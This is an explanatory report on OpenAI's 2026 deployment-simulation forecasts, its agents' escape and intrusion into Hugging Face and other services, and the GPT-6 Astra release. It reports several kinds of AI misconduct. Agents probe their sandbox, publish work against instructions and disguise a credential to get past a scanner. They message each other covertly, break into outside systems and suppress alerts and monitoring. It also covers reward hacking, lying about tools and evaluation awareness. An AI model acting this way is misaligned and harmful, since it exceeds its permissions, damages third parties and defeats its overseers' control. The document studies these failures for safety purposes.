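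Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One was that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The other was based on scores on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports these scores in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. To convert the scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the scores and actual rates of the three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and the comparison is possible only for nine categories of disallowed content.

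The researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 predictions on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, when the model had been in use for weeks. They did not look at the outcomes until 21 April, so the paper calls the forecasts "outcome-blinded". OpenAI's summary for a general audience, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls them pre-registered and does not mention the update.

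The team had good reason to disclose the update, because a forecast made after release cannot inform the decision to release, even if the forecasters have not seen the outcomes. The update also changed the predictions and therefore the results. For the simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts, the original March forecasts gave a p-value of 0.13, meaning that chance alone would produce an advantage at least that large about 13% of the time. The April forecasts gave 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors in its baselines, both of which had favoured the simulation. Correcting them changed the p-value to 0.047, and the team warns against treating this as confirmation.

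### Direction, size and the baseline that was hard to beat

A developer deciding whether to release a model first wants to know whether a fault will become more or less common. Among the disallowed-content categories whose actual rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Across all tracked categories that changed this much, including those with no Challenging Prompts score, the simulation was correct 84% of the time.

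The simulation's lead over Challenging Prompts is smaller than the scores of 92% and 54% suggest. The forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* presents these as results for GPT-5.4, but only four of the 13 cases come from that model, and the other nine are retrospective. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where the test found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation is right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. That is still a useful advantage, and the simulation needs no specially collected prompts.

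Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and realised rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and model. But some faults are hundreds of times more common than others, so anyone who knows which are common will get a high correlation. On the rates published for GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation gives a correlation of about 0.88, and repeating GPT-5.2's rates gives about 0.87.

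The formal test against that baseline points the same way. If a forecast gives a fault the probability $p$, and the graders find $K$ cases in $N$ real replies, its penalty is

$$-\left(K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right),$$

which is larger the more surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were true. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher, so the study found no overall gain over assuming that rates stay the same. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 rates, per 100,000 replies.

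| Category | GPT-5.2's realised rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's realised rate | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
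| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The forecast for lying about tools is the strongest evidence for the method. The rate more than tripled, and the simulation predicted it almost exactly. The simulation came closer than the no-change baseline in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5. It came closer in only three of the nine that changed less, because its errors were larger than the change. Developers most need forecasts for the categories that will change, but they cannot know in advance which those are. The overall result is also sensitive to which categories are included, because common faults account for most of the penalty. Leaving out just the fabricated-facts category would put the simulation ahead.

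The forecast error for emotional reliance is much smaller than the one for calculator hacking, but it may matter more. This category covers replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, which is close to the harm that followed from GPT-4o. The simulation did not predict that the rate of such replies would rise to about two and a half times its previous level.

### Calculator hacking

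In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what the developer wanted. The answer may well be right, but the model's behavior leads the user to believe that it came from a search.

The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and it is the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases. The audit found it in a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, so they conclude that the audit would have found it before release. This is the study's best evidence that the method can discover something nobody was looking for, but it rests on a single, fairly common fault that the researchers already knew about.

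The same fault produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the graders later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to be nearly solved, when it had become three times as common as before.

The researchers split the error into the part caused by the simulated environment and the part caused by the source of the prefixes. To measure the first, they had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own users (5.4 → 5.4) and compared the results with its real replies. The model and the users are the same in both, so any difference must come from the simulated environment. To measure the second, they compared 5.4 → 5.4 with 5.4 → 5.2, which differ only in the source of the prefixes. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining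 error in any category would have been about 2.5×.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software behind the live product. They say they have since fixed this. Their explanation is credible, particularly for a fault involving a browser tool, but only a new forecast with the repaired software could confirm it. Until then, a developer that sees a surprising prediction cannot easily tell whether it reflects the model or the simulation. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5× across all the forecasts and concedes that occasional large errors make the method less trustworthy for deployment decisions.

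Changes in how people use ChatGPT contributed less. Even so, the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of that. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

### How rare a fault the method can find

If a fault occurs in a share $p$ of replies, the chance that a random sample of $n$ replies contains no case at all is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. Setting this to 5% gives

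$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

If a fault appears in a fraction $p$ of replies, sampling one reply from each of about $3/p$ conversations gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For calculator hacking, this requires about 176,000 conversations at the predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but only about 8,500 at the actual rate of 35.2 per 100,000.

The sample was large enough that bad luck does not explain why the forecast was too low. OpenAI had about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2 to work with. If GPT-5.4 had behaved in the simulation as it later did in public, a sample of that size would have contained about 70 cases, whereas the forecast implies three or four. Using more conversations would have made the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the rate seen in public.

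Sample size does limit the measurement of rarer faults. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A 95% chance of seeing such a fault at least once requires about 600,000 conversations. A fault that occurs once in ten million requires 30 million, and a simulation of one million would have only about a 10% chance of containing it. Rare faults still matter for a product of this size. If a billion people each sent one message, a fault at one in 200,000 would occur 5,000 times.

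One case is also rarely enough for an audit to recognise a new kind of fault. In the registered analysis, the researchers assumed that their audit would catch any new type that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. Allowing for chance, that covers faults that occur in more than about one in 35,000 conversations. The audit of real GPT-5.4 traffic found no new type, but this result applies only to faults above that rate, and only if the assumption holds. The researchers suggest that future versions of the method could oversample risky conversations and then correct for the bias. Both they and OpenAI say that the method cannot replace red-teaming and other tests aimed at rare, severe failures.

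### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will look safer than it is. According to OpenAI, this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether a conversation came from real use or from a test. They searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They also looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model.

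On the first measure, the separate copy labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of conversations in every group of conventional tests. The conventional tests were mostly identifiable from obvious cues in their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When GPT-5.2 was given alignment tests, stated suspicion of being tested appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. Metagaming appeared in 62% to 76%, compared with 0.12% in real use. In the simulation, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

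This is the study's clearest success, and it follows from the method, since a real person wrote every prompt. It may not last as models improve. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later simulation on OpenAI employees' coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%, while the rate in the original traffic was 0.76%. That traffic came from a mixture of models, so its rate is not directly comparable. But Astra showed evaluation awareness more than three times as often as Sol on identical tasks. Graders also depend on the chain of thought to detect several kinds of dishonesty, and OpenAI reports that Astra's contains less incriminating information than its predecessor's.

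### Public conversations as a substitute

Only OpenAI can run the main experiment, because no one else has the conversations. To see what outsiders could do, the researchers repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users agreed to share their transcripts publicly in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each responded to about 100,000 of these conversations.

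Forecasts from WildChat had an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would do better on a given fault 63.9% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Outsiders also normally cannot read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the error on dishonesty and similar faults from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that could be due to chance.

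Sheahan and Carroll (2026) add in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking on these old conversations at about the rate seen in real use. An outside auditor with access to the model could in principle have found the fault. Prediction errors were about 37 times larger for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks than for the rest. A few extreme misses presumably account for that figure, since the same post gives an average error of 3.6× across all misalignment categories. WildChat's conversations are mostly short, with about two-thirds of the sample containing no more than two user messages.

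Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Their ranking almost matched one from Petri, an auditing tool built by Anthropic, for the 11 models in both. They acknowledge that a judge made by OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models. A public test that lets outsiders compare developers would still be useful, even if it only detects large differences.

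### The missing business customers

The study excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its main analysis also excludes employee traffic, Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files, and the study cites technical limits as the reason for excluding the files. It gives no specific reason for excluding business traffic, but it used only conversations that users allow OpenAI to use for improving its models, which probably explains much of that exclusion.

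The published rates therefore describe ordinary chats by consenting users, not failure rates for a company. The method relies on test conversations resembling real ones, and a company's instructions, tools and documents make its conversations different. If a firm sent 10,000 requests a day to GPT-5.4, the model would falsely claim to have completed the task about 26 times a day at the rate found in ChatGPT. The firm's figure could be much higher or lower, and the study offers no way to tell which.

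A forecast based only on chat may be wrong even about whether a new model will do better or worse in business use. The model could become more honest in chat but less careful with a company's database, and the forecast would show only the improvement. OpenAI also could not easily add data from business customers later, because many of them control their own logs. Without those logs, OpenAI would have no conversation prefixes to make the forecast from and no real replies to check it against.

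A customer that keeps its logs could run a version of the method by replaying a sample of past requests through a new model before switching to it, and comparing the replies with those from the old one. This is most useful to companies that build on one of OpenAI's dated versions, since they decide when to switch. But a firm with 10,000 past requests can expect to see only faults that occur more than about three times in 10,000. Calculator hacking, at the rate at which it actually occurred, would be barely common enough to show up.

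### Simulating tools

Agents are the hardest part of business use to simulate. A single coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, each of which may depend on files or services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would avoid the problem, but the model could then cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn of about 120,000 Codex tasks that OpenAI employees had originally carried out with GPT-5.4, while another model simulated the tools' responses. The simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time of the task, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A judge built on GPT-5.4 then compared the real and simulated versions of each final turn and tried to pick the real one. It mistook the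 simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A perfect simulation would score 50%.

That result shows only that one model could not tell the difference, after the researchers had tuned the simulator against it for eight rounds. A better check was to have GPT-5.4 redo its own tasks. OpenAI says the rates of misbehaviour in these reruns were "just about" within the margin of error of the real rates. This tests the simulated environment, which had caused the worst errors in the chat study, but not the ability to forecast a new model's behaviour. The users were also employees of an AI company working on its own code, which makes them unusual among business users.

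OpenAI now uses these simulations in its release process. For GPT-6 Astra it replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, and its monitor flagged 34 replies for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This difference is too large to be due to chance. In one of Astra's flagged replies, the user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Neither model received a flag at the highest level of severity, but by the same $3/p$ rule, finding none in 54,218 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 18,000. OpenAI cautions that these results do not directly measure safety outside the company.

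A forecast can also be unfavourable, and the developer then has to decide how to respond. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that much of that evidence came from deployment simulation, and quotes OpenAI's view that "the absolute number remains low". OpenAI released the model, which may have been reasonable. Williams and colleagues say that their estimates can inform a release decision, but they don't propose a rate at which a developer should hold a model back.

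## Failures during internal use: OpenAI's long-running model in 2026

A developer eventually has to let a new agent use real tools, which can do damage that simulated ones cannot, and its own staff are usually the first to try it. In 2026 OpenAI gave some employees access to an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. The company had announced in May that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. During this limited use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, added tests and monitoring, and then let some employees use the model again.

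OpenAI described the episode on 20 July and concluded that it "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The next day, it disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems.

### What the model did

OpenAI's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the new model often kept trying. In one case it was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's workplace chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which said to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet, and then published its work.

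OpenAI quickly closed the submission but could not take the result back, because other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite the submission, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest. The harm was slight, and the contestants may even have been grateful.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. An automated scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential, so the model disguised the credential. It wrote that it was doing this to get round the scanner, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

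The GitHub upload happened during an evaluation, and OpenAI does not say which setting produced the scanner case, though it presents both as lessons from internal use. The examples that clearly come from employees' sessions are milder, so the post is weaker evidence than it first appears that staff use reveals serious faults that tests miss.

### Why single actions can mislead

Many controls on AI agents check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract and keep the contents inside the company. The agent opens the contract, copies long passages into the summary, and saves the summary in a folder that a supplier can also read. If the agent has permission for each of these actions, a control that checks them separately will not detect the breach. A monitor can recognise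 it only by checking the whole sequence against the original instruction.

Persistence causes a separate problem, because a restriction that holds in every short test can still fail on a long task, where the model has time to make more attempts to get past it. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, a model that gave up after three attempts would get through about 3% of the time, and one that made 200 attempts would get through about 87% of the time. These figures treat the attempts as independent, so a model that learned from each refusal would succeed more often.

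OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards in response. It turned the observed failures into tests and trained the model to remember its instructions on long tasks, which its models had been bad at. It also added a monitor that reads the session as it unfolds and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The monitor can still act too late, because the purpose of a series of actions may become clear only after most of them have happened.

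OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of staff sessions in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that they caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were all of low severity. It gives no numbers, and acknowledges in a footnote that the model does not always repeat its behaviour when a session is replayed. One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to shut down on that machine, but it timed out before it ran. The "low" rating seems to reflect that luck more than what the model had tried to do.

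Outsiders soon found further gaps. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (Soni and Mehraj) reports that the pair found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The researchers examined the system as it stood on and before 21 July, the day after OpenAI's post. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers did not verify the repairs.

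### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to training runs in May and June. Agents that were supposed to work separately found that they could leave each other messages on a software service inside OpenAI's research systems. Some also reached the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. An internal team noticed signs of both in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not know about the messaging or understand its significance. They had the service rebuilt and let cybersecurity tests resume.

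The intrusion happened during those tests. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. To see what its models could do, OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than it applies to released products. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that were stuck set up a new message board, got back onto the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers. By 13 July they had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and collected credentials.

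Most of the agents already had the hidden answer. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read the public version of the grading code, which also required proof that a model had found the answer in the intended way. OpenAI's own grader did not check for this proof, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents declined to take part, and a few of those that did had noted in their reasoning that the action was probably unauthorised.

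The agents behind most of the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1. Neither of OpenAI's posts identifies it as the long-running model that staff had used. GPT-5.6 Sol agents played a smaller part by copying some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

OpenAI already used monitors to read models' reasoning during much of its training and most of its staff's coding work, but not during these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company already knew what had happened when it improved its monitoring for the investigation. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than 100-fold.

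### Limited for whom?

OpenAI uses "limited" in its account of the long-running model to describe how many employees could use it. Hugging Face was not a user of Internal Model 1, had not agreed to take part in a test, and could not pause the model. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert on OpenAI's systems led OpenAI to investigate. The approach in OpenAI's July post depends on the developer noticing a problem and stepping in, but Hugging Face noticed this intrusion before OpenAI did.

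Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models hacked four unnamed services in addition to Hugging Face. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The incident at the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, extended the problem to a government service. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* appears to refer to this incident when it lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the July attack. The article does not say whether the model was being trained or tested, or whether it accessed anyone's records. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports an allegation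 that OpenAI's agents accessed foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, but does not name the countries.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, comparing the risk to an aircraft that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who were never passengers. The comparison points to a weakness in staged release. Giving a model to fewer people limits the harm that comes from what users do with it or believe because of it. But when an agent can break out of its environment, the harm depends on which systems it can reach. The Hugging Face attack needed no users, and it happened at a stage when the developer had deliberately weakened the safeguards.

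OpenAI says the July incident "should never have occurred" and happened because the tests lacked safeguards it used elsewhere. On that view, the incident does not contradict the case for iterative deployment, since one model was in monitored use by staff and the other was in an unmonitored evaluation. The distinction is fair, but it implies that monitoring and the power to stop a model have to be in place before deployment begins, and that OpenAI had been learning this in ways that harmed other companies.

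OpenAI also has a broader argument for wide release. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, comparing AI safeguards to the better roads, seat belts and traffic laws that made cars safer. They want more of the world to help build defences, but people outside the company could not prepare for the long-running model while it was only available internally.

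### Two pauses and a return without the internet

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. The largest planned training run stayed on hold longer.

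OpenAI also began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. In August, a group of state attorneys general had called on the company to stop this kind of testing until it could show that it was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

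On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet and contacted another company's chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July, more than a week passed between the first compromise at Hugging Face and the alert that prompted OpenAI's investigation. The faster response is good evidence that the new monitoring helped, although containment failed again.

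OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It used the pause to have teams of AI agents attack its training systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept a few outside connections after July for purposes such as logging and authentication, and that the agents found flaws in almost every one of these services.

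Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. Models that need to learn how to use the web now practise on a stored copy of it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI will keep this rule until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that it has not explained what those safeguards would be. The rule protects outsiders during training. It also means that an agent may first have access to the live internet when employees start using the agent, so internal deployment becomes a more important test.

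### Safety cases and rules for each stage

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries rely on them. On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that treat safety cases as "an aspirational north star", according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. The guidelines recommend penalising models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, keeping records that agents cannot alter, and limiting how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI said the guidelines did not cover internal or external deployment, so they would not have applied to employees' use of the long-running model.

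OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. In research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring because it cannot yet trust the model's alignment. Once employees use the model for practical work, with access to company code, Slack and more of the internet, OpenAI depends more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding software. The company says it has introduced new processes, including safety cases, and has been willing to hold back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

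This describes the risk better than the July post did, because it treats research as a stage that can harm outsiders. But requiring a safety review does little to define what evidence would make a model fail. OpenAI names its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as possible reviewers.

The safeguards for internal use remained unreliable after the summer's repairs. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says that, according to the state's attorney general, OpenAI reported in early October that agents used by its staff had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

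### The dispute over outside assessors

On 12 September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz and ITPro describe the arrangements.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two published reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential information |
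| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; the scope of a second study, on monitoring, is not settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

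Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the assessors cannot read the company's Slack, and OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar objections. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more. The three have a grievance against the company, but they were closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

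Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The article's point about METR is easy to confirm because OpenAI acknowledged that the study would be narrower than METR had proposed.

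OpenAI says that the assessors will get source code, unreleased models and training data, and that the terms balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Developers can legitimately worry that embedded staff could carry secrets to competitors. Apollo's terms are better than those of the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not independently reveal what OpenAI had removed from their public summary. Apollo's terms allow it to explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

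Mowshowitz's most serious objection is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. In May, one team could see the warning signs, but the signs did not reach the people who later had to act on them. An assessor who studies only models and tests could easily miss such a failure.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on the day it announced the assessors. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions, and created a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

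The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) points out that no court has tested these claims. OpenAI itself published that its agents broke into Hugging Face, that a team had seen warning signs in May, and that the monitors were not running, so these facts are not in serious dispute. Bonta's office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", which is for the court to decide. The May warnings might support the state. In OpenAI's favour, the company had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped through previously unknown software flaws.

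Bonta's office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. This count does not measure how serious the incidents were, and the office complains that the company has not answered its detailed questions about them. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published, the organisations it had notified and its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. Reuters reports breakouts at other AI companies too, and says that OpenAI and others often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found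 them.

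## GPT-6 Astra: release by customer group, and an update withheld

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, less than two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It was the first model whose hacking abilities the company rated Critical, the highest level in its safety rules. OpenAI gave customers access in groups, and gave some of them functions that it withheld from others. Later that month it held back an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was dissatisfied with the model's behaviour. It released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

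### High and Critical

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to rate how much severe harm a model could cause through cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, or AI self-improvement. It rates a model High in cybersecurity if the model can write working remote attacks on well-defended systems using zero-days (flaws the defenders do not yet know about), or if it gives meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases such a model.

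OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for rating a model Critical, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish. Roughly, a Critical model can do a skilled attacker's job rather than just help with it, as a High model does.

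A Critical model could cause harm without any malicious user, so it needs safeguards during development as well as before release. Astra's safeguards included encrypting saved copies, monitoring all tool use, and requiring the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. OpenAI itself decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and *Path to Astra* sets no maximum failure rate for them.

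### From the warning to the release

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating.

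Strong evidence supported the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August. Astra again did much better than Sol, and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

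OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the first customers were members of Daybreak, OpenAI's program for organisations that defend computer systems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* describes these customers as a limited set of organisations and gives the order in which everyone else gets access.

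| Group | Access from | What it received | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | Before release | Astra as a coding agent, after a period of restricted use | Monitoring of all tool use, with staff able to stop a task |
| Small group of alpha testers | Launch | Advanced cybersecurity functions | Security work only |
| Daybreak customers | 3 September | Astra, with fewer cybersecurity refusals planned through Daybreak Blue | Some attack tasks still refused |
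| ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise | The following days | Astra for general work, including secure code review | No proof-of-concept attacks; users may have to review flagged actions |
| API and Amazon Web Services | The following days | The same model inside customers' own software | The same refusals; a flagged API task stops |

The accounts differ on when Daybreak customers received the advanced functions. On 1 September OpenAI planned to give these functions to the testers first, then expand access through Daybreak Blue. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that approved Daybreak participants could use Astra for authorised vulnerability research from 3 September. The testers may have been Daybreak participants, which would reconcile the two accounts.

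OpenAI does not say in *Path to Astra* or its safety overview whether a company's administrator had to switch Astra on. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that Enterprise and Edu administrators had to approve a later option, GPT-6.2's Ultrafast mode, which uses up a customer's allowance sooner. A switch for the model itself would be more useful for safety, because a cautious company could wait while others found the faults.

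The difference between the last two rows of the table matters for businesses. When the monitor flags an action in ChatGPT or Codex, a person may be able to approve it so the work can continue. Software that calls the API often runs with nobody watching, and a task that stops halfway can leave some records changed and others not. OpenAI warned that the monitor could stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

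### The evidence that Astra was safe enough

OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra exceeding its permissions on its own. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The released product adds classifiers, programs that check requests and replies for signs of misuse, so a jailbreak that works on the model must also get past them.

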